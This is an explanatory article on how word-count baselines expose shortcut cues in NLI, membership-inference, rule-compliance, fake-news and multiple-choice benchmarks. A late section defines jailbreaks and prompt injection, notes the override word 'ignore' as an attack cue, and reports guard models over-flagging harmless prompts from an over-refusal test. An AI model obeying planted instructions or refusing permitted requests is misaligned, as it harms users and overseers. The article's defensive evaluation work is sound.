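This equals one half only if the word was balanced to begin with (p = 1/2), the editor added every occurrence of it (a = 1), or the edits changed the label half the time (s = 1/2). An editor cannot insert every missing word into every text, so Gardner and colleagues recommend changing the label about half the time, regardless of which words change. They regard this as a guideline, because human edits never satisfy the independence assumption.

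The condition applies to the edited texts on their own. If every edit changes the label but keeps the word, a share of 0.8 becomes 0.2. The edited texts are then as skewed as the originals, but in the opposite direction, so combining equal numbers of both gives a share of 0.5. The best rate of label changes therefore depends on whether the originals stay in the dataset.

Gardner and colleagues compared two existing sets of edits. For BoolQ, a collection of yes/no questions about paragraphs, the median rate of label changes per word was 0.43, and almost no word in the edited questions was significantly associated with one answer. For IMDb film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many words associated with one label as the originals. Editors probably reversed a review's sentiment by replacing its sentiment words, which would leave a word like "amazing"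 as a sign of a positive review.

### Counterfactuals written by a language model

For NLI, editing only the premise can avoid this problem. The hypothesis keeps its give-away words, but the new premise makes a different label correct. In December 2025, Román Jaimes automated this with GPT-5 mini, which edited the premises of SNLI examples whose hypotheses contained the strongest give-away word pairs. Two language models had to approve each edit.

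The network was an ELECTRA-Small model that had already been trained on SNLI. The final training set combined 14,631 original pairs, an edited version of each, and 29,262 other SNLI pairs. Román Jaimes drew the other pairs afresh for each pass through the data, so that the network would stay accurate on ordinary examples. The last column below gives the share of cases in which it labelled both the original and the edited version correctly.

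| Training | SNLI accuracy | Accuracy on originals and edits | Both versions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| SNLI, then originals and edits | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| SNLI, then originals and edits with fresh SNLI pairs | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

Adding the fresh pairs reduced the network's drop on SNLI from 5.3 points to one point, while the gain on the edited pairs stayed the same.

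It is less clear that the network stopped using the cues. GPT-5 mini's edits swapped entailments and contradictions and turned neutral pairs into one or the other, but never made a pair neutral. In the test pairs, "Nobody is" therefore went from 100% contradiction to half contradiction and half entailment, and it still rules out neutral. A hypothesis-only model can score at most 50% on these pairs, because the two versions share a hypothesis but have different labels. It scored 49.3%, which is closer to that maximum than to the majority baseline of 41.7%, although Román Jaimes describes it as close to the baseline.

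The edits may also have a recognisable style. A network that could distinguish GPT-5 mini's edited premises from the originals might learn to associate "nobody is" with contradiction after an original premise and with entailment after an edited one. Because the same procedure produced the test pairs, the network would then do well on them without using the meaning of either premise. Training a classifier to tell edited premises from original ones would be a simple check, and testing the network on edits written by people would be a better one.

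### Different instructions for writers

Preventing an artifact is easier than repairing it. Gururangan and colleagues suggest encouraging writers to use a wider range of strategies, and running a simple classifier during collection to flag overused ones. Gardner and colleagues suggest showing writers an image instead of a text, so they have no wording to copy, or asking them to include randomly chosen words, which are unlikely to be associated with one label. They also suggest collecting the training and test sets in different ways, so that a cue from the first is less likely to work on the second.

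Instructions can be much stricter when a language model writes the hypotheses. After a pilot showed that frequent words were tied to labels, *SEA-NLI* banned those words. It also required GPT-5.2 to avoid simple negation in contradictions, hedges such as "might" in neutral hypotheses, and words such as "all" and "never" in both. The three hypotheses for a premise could differ in length by at most four words.

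Some cues survived these rules. The makers tested a simple classifier that labels the longest hypotheses entailment, the shortest neutral and those in between contradiction. Its F1 score was 51% before filtering. After filtering, it was 39% on the normal part of the dataset and 54% on the hard part, which consists of rewritten pairs. The makers attribute the 54% to a surplus of entailments in the hard part. A consistent difference in length of even a few words can evidently reveal the label, and banning words does not remove that difference.

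### How much balancing is enough

Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that balancing can ever solve the problem. Balancing too little leaves cues in combinations of words. In their example, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative, so every pair of words predicts the label even though no single word does.

Balancing a dataset too much removes what a model is supposed to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky illustrate this with the exclusive-or function, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Neither input alone helps predict the output, but the two together determine it. If the pairs of inputs were balanced too, each pair would occur equally often with both outputs, and no model could learn the function. In the same way, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text would leave nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky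 leave open whether there is a useful point between balancing too little and too much, and whether any procedure could find it.

They also argue against balancing the data completely, because that would remove the default knowledge that models need. If gifts appeared equally often with happiness and unhappiness in the training data, a model would not learn that people are usually happy to receive them.

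Schwartz and Stanovsky's argument is strongest against attempts to remove every correlation from training data. Gardner and colleagues ask for balance only in simple features such as single words, which is far from removing all signal. A balanced test set prevents a model from scoring well by always assuming the usual case, but the model can still learn the usual case from other data. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some harmful correlations and can improve generalisation. They also make an exception for social stereotypes, which they do not want models to use as defaults.

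The first alternative they propose is richer training data, with more negation, sarcasm, humour and metaphor, so that a model learns how context changes a word's effect. They would also let models abstain or ask for more information. For example, they gave a sentiment model the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought." A reader can't tell from this whether the writer was pleased, but the model classified it as positive with 99.99% confidence, probably because of "great" and "surprise".

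Finally, they propose replacing large training sets with a few examples or none, and putting the effort into larger test sets. A model that never trains on SNLI's 549,367 training pairs has less chance to learn their quirks. This helps only partly, because prompted models can use such cues too.

### Reweighting the training data

Serrano and colleagues tested whether balancing single words changes what a neural model learns. They kept every example and gave each one a weight, so that rare combinations such as "nobody" with entailment counted for more. They used an optimisation procedure to search for weights that would split each word's weighted occurrences equally among the labels. For SNLI, this meant balancing 3,866 words at once.

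They did this for SNLI, MultiNLI, QNLI and QQP. In QNLI, a model decides whether a sentence answers a question, and in QQP, whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates. The table gives the average gap between the label shares of a word, or a pair of adjacent words, and the overall label shares.

| Dataset | Words, before | Words, after | Word pairs, before | Word pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
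| SNLI | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| QNLI | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| QQP | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |
| MultiNLI | 0.022 | 0.084 | – | – |

The procedure failed on MultiNLI, where the words were least skewed to begin with. On the other three datasets, it made single words more balanced but word pairs less balanced. The gap for word pairs doubled on SNLI, a problem Schwartz and Stanovsky had predicted.

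Serrano and colleagues then trained RoBERTa-large on the weighted data. For the 50 words most strongly associated with each label, they compared the model's accuracy on test examples with the word's usual label and on those with another label. A permutation test gave the probability of a difference at least as large if the model's errors were spread at random.

For SNLI, the highest of these probabilities in three training runs was about 2 × 10⁻²³ without the weights and 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ with them. For QQP, it rose from 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁵. Both are still far too small for chance to be a plausible explanation. The evidence of bias disappeared only on QNLI, where it was weak from the start. Recurrent networks trained from scratch on the weighted data were also biased, including on QNLI, so pretraining does not explain the remaining bias.

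Serrano and colleagues suggest that, besides the word pairs, the examples with unusual labels are part of the reason. They are few, so a model sees little variety even if they are weighted heavily. Some may also be of poor quality. A photo caption rarely shows what someone's "favorite" thing is, so an example with that word labelled entailment or contradiction may well be mislabelled, and weighting it heavily makes the error more influential.

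They conclude that changing the distribution of existing training data may not be enough to reduce a model's bias. The experiment supports a more limited claim, because the SNLI weights removed only 30% of the average gap and left the data skewed. The permutation test measures how certain a difference is and gives little information about its size, so it cannot show how much the weights helped. A model that ignored give-away words might also do worse on examples with unusual labels if those examples are noisier.

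For NLI, Serrano and colleagues counted a word as present if it was in either the premise or the hypothesis. The weights could therefore balance "sleeping" overall by giving more weight to non-contradictions with the word in the premise, while leaving it a strong sign of contradiction in hypotheses. Anyone who reweights an NLI dataset should balance the hypothesis words separately.

### Training against a hypothesis-only model

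The other approach leaves the data alone and changes the training. In product-of-experts training, as *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) describes it, one first trains a weak model and freezes it. For NLI, this can be a hypothesis-only model. One then trains the main model on both sentences, but calculates the loss from the combined prediction of the two. If b(l) is the weak model's probability for label l, m(l) the main model's, and y the correct label, the loss is:

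loss = −log [b(y) × m(y) / Σ over l of b(l) × m(l)]

Suppose the hypothesis contains "nobody", and the hypothesis-only model gives contradiction a probability of 0.9 and the other two labels 0.05 each, while the main model still gives the three labels equal probability. If the correct label is contradiction, the loss is only 0.11, compared with 1.10 in ordinary training. Because the hypothesis-only model already predicts the label, training does little to teach the main model the cue. If the correct label is entailment, the loss is 3.00, which pushes the main model to use evidence in the premise that outweighs the word.

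After training, researchers discard the weak model and use the main model alone. The main model may lose some accuracy on the original test set, where the cues still predict the label. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019) therefore evaluates such models on test sets from a different source. It also describes a version where the main model learns how much to rely on the weak model for each example. This can fail if the main model learns to ignore the weak one, so the loss includes a penalty that keeps the weak model's contribution from becoming uniform.

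The weak model could even be naive Bayes, but its overconfident probabilities would need correcting first. Otherwise, the main model would learn almost nothing from many examples that the words only partly explain.

Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, reports that the method barely lowered accuracy. ELECTRA-Small scored 89.30% on SNLI after ordinary training and 89.10% after product-of-experts training. The share of its predictions that agreed with a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.00%.

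Despite the title, the loss in the paper is not a product of experts. Mathew multiplies each example's ordinary loss by a weight, which is then divided by the average weight:

weight = 1 / (c^1.5 + ε)

Here c is the highest probability the hypothesis-only model gives to any label, and ε is a small constant. The weight depends on how confident that model is, but not on whether its prediction is correct. An entailment example containing "nobody" therefore gets a low weight, whereas a real product of experts would give it a large loss. Such examples could teach the main model not to rely on the word.

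The fall in agreement is also hard to interpret. A perfect model would agree with the hypothesis-only model as often as the hypothesis-only model is right. Mathew gives the hypothesis-only accuracy as 57.7% in the text and 45.8% in a table. The 57.7% figure cannot belong to the same comparison, because two models with accuracies of 89.1% and 57.7% must both be right on at least 46.8% of the examples, which is more than the final agreement reported. If 45.8% is correct, agreement fell from four points above a perfect model's level to slightly below it, which would be a real but small improvement.

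Mathew also reports a gain from 78.9% to 82.7% on 150 examples with negation and high word overlap. The gain is about six examples and could easily be due to chance. The results are compatible with a modest benefit from reweighting, but they don't test product-of-experts training.

### Checking the repair

After changing a dataset, one should train a new baseline on the changed data, because the old classifier can only find the old cues, and a filter may have removed every example that the classifier gets right. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the standard procedure, which is to reduce both the training and test examples to one part of the input, train a model from scratch and test it. One should also make a new word list and, given Serrano and colleagues' results, include word pairs in it.

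None of these checks can test a change in the training method, because the data and their give-away words stay the same. One has to test the model itself instead, preferably on edited premises that were not used in the repair.

A high score from the new baseline shows that the repair failed, but a low score is much less informative. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this with two artificial versions of SNLI. In one, they made three copies of each example, gave each a different label, and replaced the premise with the name of that label. Every hypothesis then occurs equally often with all three labels, so a hypothesis-only model cannot beat chance, but a model that also sees the premise can read the answer there.

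A premise-only model would expose that trick, so the other version hides the label in both sentences. Feng and colleagues added one code word to the premise and one to the hypothesis:

| Code word in premise | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

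Each code word occurs once with every label, so neither sentence alone helps predict the label. Naive Bayes would fail even if it received both sentences. A neural model can memorise the nine combinations and reach 100%. A simple classifier could find such a pattern only if it had features that combine a premise word with a hypothesis word.

Feng and colleagues found a milder case in the real SNLI. A BERT model trained on the hypotheses alone scored 70.1%. Adding only the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the hypothesis-only model's errors. For instance, the model learned that "The young boy is crying" is a contradiction if the premise ends in "camera", apparently because children in such captions are usually smiling.

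Feng and colleagues treat the extra noun as useless to a person, and therefore as an artifact. This is more plausible for "camera" than for another of their examples, where the noun is "train" and the hypothesis is that a boy is playing with toys. "Train" comes from the phrase "toy train", so it is reasonable evidence for the hypothesis. Some of the 15% is therefore probably legitimate, but the experiment still shows that a hypothesis-only model misses patterns that a full-input model can use.

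The below-chance scores on *SEA-NLI* are uninformative because they come from prompting two versions of Gemma 3 without any training on the dataset's hypotheses, so the models could not learn its particular cues. Elazar and colleagues define a hypothesis-only baseline in the usual sense, as a supervised classifier trained on the hypotheses, and the *SEA-NLI* test does not fit that definition.

A score below chance is no better than a score at chance. The model may favour one answer, or the cues it knows from other data may point to the wrong answer here, which filtering can cause. A classifier trained on the new data could learn to reverse those cues. On the English version of the hard part, the makers' own length rule had an F1 of 54%, while the two prompted language models scored 23% and 24%, so the prompted scores do little to rule out cues in the data.

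A real check would be to train naive Bayes on the English hypotheses with cross-validation, keeping hypotheses for the same premise in the same fold. The normal part has 1,443 examples with nearly balanced labels, so a score more than about 2.5 percentage points above one third would be evidence of give-away words. With so few examples, a score at one third would rule out only the most frequent give-away words.

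## Applying the check to safety, security and multiple-choice benchmarks

The check withholds the part of the input that the task is supposed to require and trains a word-count classifier on the rest. Which part to withhold depends on the benchmark. For NLI it is the premise, and for a multiple-choice exam it is the question. For a detector that is supposed to apply a rule, it is the rule, and for an attack that is supposed to extract information from a language model, it is the model itself.

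### Membership inference

A membership inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a text was in a model's training data. Such attacks could help show that a company trained on copyrighted books, or that test questions leaked into the training data. Many of them use the probabilities that the model assigns to the text, which tend to be higher if the model was trained on it.

Evaluating an attack requires texts that were in the training data (members) and texts that were not (non-members). Companies often keep their training data secret, so researchers have assembled both sets after a model's release. They took members from sources the model was probably trained on, and non-members from similar but later sources.

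In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tried to separate members from non-members in eight such datasets without querying any model. The table compares their results with the best published attacks. Some rows give the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing. The others give the share of members found when the method wrongly flags 5% or 1% of non-members. Guessing would find 5% or 1% of members, respectively.

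| Dataset | Measure | Best attack | Without the model | Evidence used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members found at 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% | Word counts |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 | Word counts |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 | Selected phrases |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 | Word counts |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | Members found at 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% | Years in citations |
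| arXiv, one month against the next | Members found at 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% | Selected words |
| LAION-MI | Members found at 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% | Selected character sequences |
| Gutenberg | Members found at 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% | Selected phrases |

Only three of these scores come from a bag of words. For the "selected" rows, Das and colleagues ranked words, phrases or character sequences by how much more often they occurred in members than in non-members, then classified any held-out text containing one of the top-ranked items as a member.

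In three rows, the method that doesn't use the model leads by less than a percentage point. A method that cannot query the model should do no better than guessing, so the small margins hardly matter. If it reaches an AUC of 0.80, an attack with the same score may have detected nothing about the model.

The BookMIA result depends on the train-test split. The dataset consists of excerpts from 100 books, so a classifier can learn a character's name from one excerpt and recognise the same book in another. When Das and colleagues kept each author's books together in either the training or the test data, the AUC fell from 0.914 to 0.803. Word counts therefore no longer beat the published attack's 0.880, but they still score far above the 0.5 expected by chance.

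Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) ran a similar check in *SoK*, using word counts and a random forest, a classifier that combines many small decision trees, and listed the most predictive words. On WikiMIA, where the AUC was 0.99, these were mostly years, because the members are Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and the non-members are about events from 2023 onwards. On BookMIA, where the AUC was 0.94, they included "didn" and "wasn", left over when the program split "didn't" and "wasn't" at the apostrophe. On a set of paper abstracts, which rarely contain dates, the AUC was only 0.60, and the words reflected changes in research topics.

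Word counts can reveal membership even when a dataset is carefully matched. The Gutenberg dataset contains old books that volunteers put online before or after February 2019. It includes only books first published between 1850 and 1910, so that members and non-members would be equally old. Word counts still separated the two groups almost perfectly, because the website had changed the standard text it adds to each book. After Meeus and colleagues cut the first and last tenth of every book, the AUC was still 0.89, partly because of old spellings such as "mediæval".

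LAION-MI, a set of image captions, shows why an average can mislead. Its makers trained a classifier to tell members from non-members and kept a subset on which the classifier did poorly. But the non-member captions had passed through a translation program that could not produce certain characters. One of these characters, a special kind of space, occurs in 0.3% of member captions and in no non-member captions. The space hardly affects the AUC, but it identifies a few members with near certainty. This matters if a study reports how many members an attack finds at a 1% false-alarm rate.

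These results undermine the claim that attack scores on such datasets show that language models reveal their training data. They also undermine the use of these datasets to rank attacks or to test whether a model has "unlearned" a text. They do not prove that the attacks fail, since an attack could detect both membership and the difference in dates.

The remedy is to split the data at random before training the model. The Pile, a large public text collection, has an official test set, and several open models were trained only on the rest. Das and colleagues also recommend DataComp and DataComp-LM, two projects whose models were trained on random samples of a larger collection. The developers filtered most of these training samples, so one has to apply the same filter to the non-members, the texts left out of training.

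Meeus and colleagues confirmed that this works against word cues. On seven parts of the Pile, a word-count classifier had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.55. They then ran older and newer attacks on a lightly cleaned version of the Pile split, and none did significantly better than guessing.

Another possible cause of the poor results is that random splits leave a lot of shared text between members and non-members. In the Wikipedia part of the Pile, the average overlap in seven-word sequences is 32.5%. A model may have seen much of a "non-member" during training, which makes the task harder and the label less meaningful. Removing the overlapping non-members can bring the word cues back, because those that remain are unusual. Strict removal raised the word-count AUC to 0.73 for arXiv papers and 0.86 for computer code, while milder removal left it near 0.5 except for code. It is therefore worth repeating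 the word-count check after removing duplicates from a random split.

Later work has adopted the remedy only in part. Meeus and colleagues' survey lists five papers from 2024 that proposed new attacks and used both a version of the Pile split and WikiMIA or similar data. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, also report results on the Pile, but their main experiments still include WikiMIA and BookMIA. They acknowledge the shift in dates and reply that few other benchmarks suit OpenAI's closed models, whose training data are unknown. The scores are still hard to interpret, even though this constraint is real.

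Hallinan and colleagues also built a harder dataset from two versions of the same Wikipedia summaries, one from the end of 2016 and one from 2024 or later. Using the same summaries largely removes differences in topic, and they kept the two versions within 20% of each other in length. The split is still not random, because every non-member is an updated text. An update may well mention a recent year, so this dataset needs the word-count check too.

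### Rule compliance

Some detectors decide whether a case breaks a written rule, such as a data-protection law or a website's content policy. The answer should depend on both the case and the rule. For example, keeping a customer's data for 400 days breaks a 90-day limit but not a two-year limit.

In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) used a bag-of-words classifier to audit seven public benchmarks for these detectors. They report AUROC, another name for AUC.

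| Benchmark | Text the classifier used | AUROC | Audit's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaBench | Conversation | 0.982 | Degenerate |
| AIReg-Bench | Technical documentation | 0.957 | Degenerate |
| SafePyramid | Rule only | Over 0.90 | Degenerate |
| OmniCompliance | Rule and description of the case | 0.896 | Degenerate |
| CompliBench | One reply by an AI assistant | 0.879 | Borderline |
| FlexBench | AI response | 0.802 | Clean |
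| IFEval | Prompt | 0.574 | Clean |

A benchmark is "degenerate" if the word-count score is high and Sadhu and colleagues' own detector does not clearly beat it. The verdict therefore depends partly on how good their detector is. FlexBench passes, but an AUROC of 0.80 without the rule is still a reason for caution. A high score on any of the four degenerate benchmarks does not show that a detector applies the rule it receives.

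SafePyramid has the opposite weakness to the other benchmarks. Its conversations alone give an AUROC of exactly 0.5, but the rule alone gives more than 0.90, because the label depends heavily on which rule the question is about. A check that withheld only the rule would have missed this weakness. SafePyramid contains a core set of matched pairs with opposite labels, on which every word feature scored 0.5, so that part is much more useful for testing detectors.

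The audit traces most of the cues to people or language models knowing the intended label before they wrote the text. A writer who knows that a case has to be a violation tends to reveal it in the wording, as happened with SNLI's false captions. Having experts label the documents afterwards does not remove the cues, since words still predict the expert labels in AIReg-Bench, though the exact score is uncertain with only 120 documents. IFEval, where a program checks whether a response followed instructions, has by far the weakest word cues.

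The cases in OmniCompliance originally included their outcomes, such as a fine of 725,000 euros. After Sadhu and colleagues deleted these outcomes, a classifier trained on word counts from the rule and the case together still scored 0.896. Without the rule, the score rose to 0.931, presumably because words that did little to predict the label had diluted the useful ones. The check should therefore include training on each part of the input separately, as with SNLI's premises.

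A word-count classifier reached an AUROC of 0.982 and an F1 of 0.88 on DynaBench when cross-validated within the test set of 543 conversations. But when Sadhu and colleagues trained it on the benchmark's published training split, its F1 on the test set was only 0.51 to 0.61. About half of the test conversations are violations, so labeling every conversation a violation would give an F1 of 0.66.

The first result shows that violations and permitted conversations in the test set use different words, so a detector can tell them apart without the rule. If several conversations came from the same scenario and had the same label, ordinary cross-validation would exaggerate this difference, but the true AUROC could be much lower than 0.982 and still be well above the 0.5 expected by chance.

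In the second result, a classifier that learns from the training data which words go with violations gains almost nothing on the test data, so these cues do not carry over from the training split. The audit therefore gives no reason to think that models trained on the published split get their scores from word counts. The cues are a greater concern for methods fitted on part of the test set and for models that learned similar cues elsewhere.

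The results of existing detectors support this caution. LPG-4B is a guard model, a language model trained to screen text, and it can read a custom rule. The DynaBench task is supposed to require the rule, but LPG-4B did best without it. Its AUROC was 0.913 with no rule, 0.681 with the correct rule, and 0.687 with a rule from an unrelated case. Sadhu and colleagues suggest that the rule pushed part of the conversation out of the model's limited input. Four other guard models and a general language model scored only 0.52 to 0.57, so not every model uses the cues.

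Sadhu and colleagues ran the same check on seven safety datasets, which ask whether a text is harmful. Classifiers using word counts scored between 0.77 and 0.90. In the audit, two of these datasets also count as degenerate. These scores mean something different, because there is no rule to withhold and the classifier receives the whole text. Some words are legitimate clues to harm, just as some are to the topic of a news article. A high score shows that the dataset is an easy test, but finding out whether it is also misleading requires looking at the words.

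### Jailbreak and prompt-injection detectors

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, Luo and Gowda (2026) trained a detector that receives only the model's answer. It applies logistic regression to TF-IDF features, which are word and phrase counts weighted toward terms found in few texts.

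The detector's AUC was 0.70 on answers from DistilGPT-2, a small and weakly aligned model, and 0.67 on answers from Gemma, which is better at refusing. Luo and Gowda also report the area under the precision–recall curve, which reflects how many of the flagged answers are real jailbreaks. Random scores would give an area roughly equal to the share of jailbreaks in the data. The detector's area was 0.18 for DistilGPT-2 and 0.05 for Gemma, where about 2% of the answers were jailbreaks. A second method, which looks for inconsistencies between several answers to the same prompt, caught more jailbreaks but raised many false alarms.

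None of the 50 features that the detector weighted most heavily towards a jailbreak was a term for something harmful. Sixteen were typical of instructions, such as "start by", "here are" and "you should". Expressions of refusal, such as "unfortunately", and formal words, such as "therefore", counted against a jailbreak. One highly weighted feature, "url_0", was probably left over from processing the data.

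This explains one of the false alarms, in which the detector flagged a refusal as a jailbreak. The model had declined to write a threatening message and offered help instead, introducing a list with "here are some resources". The detector also missed harmful answers written as a story or description. An AUC of 0.70 therefore does not show that the detector recognises harm.

The labels may be partly responsible. Luo and Gowda labelled the answers with two automatic judges rather than people. One judge looked for refusals and the other for "harmful or instruction-like behaviour". If the second judge counted instructional style as evidence of a jailbreak, the detector learned to do the same. There were also few successful jailbreaks. Of these, 3 of 16 from DistilGPT-2 and 1 of 4 from Gemma contained at least one typical instructional phrase. The phrases are clearly not necessary for a jailbreak,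 but there are too few examples to show how reliable they are as clues.

Prompt-injection detectors can have a similar problem. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in text, such as a web page, for an AI system to follow. If a benchmark contrasts attacks with ordinary text, a word such as "ignore" may occur mostly in the attacks. A detector could then do well on the benchmark by relying on that word, and still flag the question "How do I make Git ignore a folder?"

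NotInject, a test set from 2024, addresses this by collecting harmless prompts that contain such trigger words. Every alarm on it is false, so the result is easy to interpret. To build a small version for another benchmark, one can rank the words in the attacks by p(attack|w), write harmless prompts that contain the top words, and compare the false-alarm rates before and after replacing those words. The comparison is needed because a detector may flag a prompt for its subject rather than for a particular word.

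Guard models that screen for harmful requests also flag harmless ones. Sadhu and colleagues found that one of them, WildGuard, flagged 75% of the harmless prompts they took from OR-Bench, a test of excessive refusal. A model can therefore score well on ordinary safety benchmarks and still have a serious weakness, though this result does not establish whether single words caused the false alarms.

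False alarms matter more in deployment than on a balanced benchmark. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, a detector that catches every attack but flags 5% of harmless prompts will raise about 50 false alarms for each attack. A benchmark report should therefore give the false-alarm rate on harmless prompts that contain trigger words separately from overall accuracy.

### A fake-news corpus with 99% accuracy

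Deciding whether a news story is true normally requires evidence from outside the story. Text classifiers have no such evidence, yet many have reached about 99% accuracy on the ISOT corpus, which is also distributed on the data-science site Kaggle. The corpus contains 21,417 real articles, all from Reuters, and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged.

Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, first gave a classifier only the subject field of each article. It classified every test article correctly, because the real articles are all labelled "politicsNews" or "worldnews" and the fake ones have six other subject labels.

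The text also has obvious cues. "(Reuters)" appears in 99.2% of the real articles and almost none of the fake ones. The dataset contains duplicates too, so with an ordinary random split, 19% of the test articles occur word for word in the training data. Verma removed the subject field, the agency's name and the duplicates, then trained several classifiers on the remaining text. Naive Bayes had an F1 of 0.956, the best linear classifier 0.991 and DistilBERT 0.999.

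Many weak cues remained. Logistic regression had an F1 of 0.981, and deleting the 1,000 words with the largest weights reduced it to 0.926. Training on 543 articles gave an F1 of 0.933. Words such as "said" and the names of weekdays pointed to real news, while "video" and "getty", which came from a photo agency's credits, pointed to fake news. These words reflect the habits of particular publishers and are not evidence of whether a story is true. As with SNLI, deleting the best-known words would not fix the dataset.

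To test how well the cues work on new subjects, Verma trained on some subjects and tested on others. The share of fake articles also changed, from 46% to 12%, which lowers F1 by itself. After correcting for this, the best linear classifier had an F1 of 0.94 and DistilBERT had 0.69, although DistilBERT was better on the random split. Splitting the articles by date made little difference, presumably because publishers kept the same style throughout the period. A split by date is therefore a poor test for this corpus, even though dates were the main giveaway in several membership datasets.

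Finally, Verma trained the models on all of ISOT and tested them on LIAR, a set of 1,267 short political statements rated by fact-checkers. Their AUCs were between 0.54 and 0.57, and every model was less accurate than labeling all the statements true. Some of the drop may be due to length, since LIAR statements average 18 words and ISOT articles average 415. But together with the subject-field result, the LIAR result leaves little support for the claim that 99% accuracy on ISOT measures the ability to detect false news, rather than mainly the ability to tell Reuters from other publishers.

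### Multiple-choice questions without the question

For a multiple-choice benchmark, the check withholds the question and keeps the answer options. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the right answer from the options alone. They used a benchmark's training split if it had one. Otherwise, they trained on half of the test set and tested on the other half.

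The last column of the table corrects for lucky guesses. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest, its accuracy with m options is k + (1 − k)/m, so:

k = (accuracy − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

| Benchmark | Options | Guessing | Accuracy without the question | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 41% | 34% |
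| MMMU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, with extra wrong answers written by GPT-4 Turbo. The extra options lower the chance of a lucky guess from 25% to 10%, but a model that sees only the options can identify the correct answer more often than on MMLU. Chandak and colleagues suspect that wrong answers written by language models are easier to recognise. MMMU-Pro asks about images, and the model received neither the image nor the question.

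GoldenSwag, an earlier repair of HellaSwag, shows how a new cue can go unnoticed. Prompted models score lower on it than on HellaSwag when they see only the options, but after training, Qwen3-4B scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag. Training also made a large difference on MMLU-Pro, where the same model scored only 23% when prompted.

These figures come from a trained language model, so the cues need not be single words. In one MMLU-Pro question, the right answer is much longer than the others. In another, nine options end in the unit "J/K" and the right answer is a plain "0". Naive Bayes on single words would probably miss both cues, because it scores each option separately and the cues depend on comparing the options.

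To measure how well single words predict the right answer, one can train naive Bayes on the options in the training questions, treating each option as a separate text labelled "right" or "wrong". For each test question, the classifier picks the option with the highest ratio of p(right) to p(wrong). All the options of a question must stay in the same split. If naive Bayes scores near 10% on a benchmark where a language model reaches 41%, the model is probably using something other than single words.

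Chandak and colleagues also tried DeBERTa, an older and smaller model. It did about as well as Qwen3-4B on some benchmarks but failed to learn even the training data on those with ten options, such as MMLU-Pro. Someone who tried only DeBERTa might have concluded that MMLU-Pro had no cues, so it is important to check that a baseline has learned its training data before trusting a low score.

High accuracy from the answer options alone weakens the claim that a benchmark score measures the ability to answer the questions. But models may not use the same cues when they see the question, and some of their success without it may be legitimate. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) reports that excluding cases in which models had worked out the question from the options reduced the share of TruthfulQA questions with an apparent shortcut from 83% to 6%.

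Chandak and colleagues propose removing the options from the benchmark. The model writes its own answer, and a second model compares it with the reference answer. On difficult mathematics problems, they measured how well each scoring method agreed with a reliable automatic checker, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Multiple-choice scoring reached 0.26, while answer matching with a small language model reached 0.97. But many questions, such as "Which of the following is correct?", make no sense without their options. Filtering out the questions that seemed to need their options left about 5,500 of MMLU-Pro's 12,000 questions.
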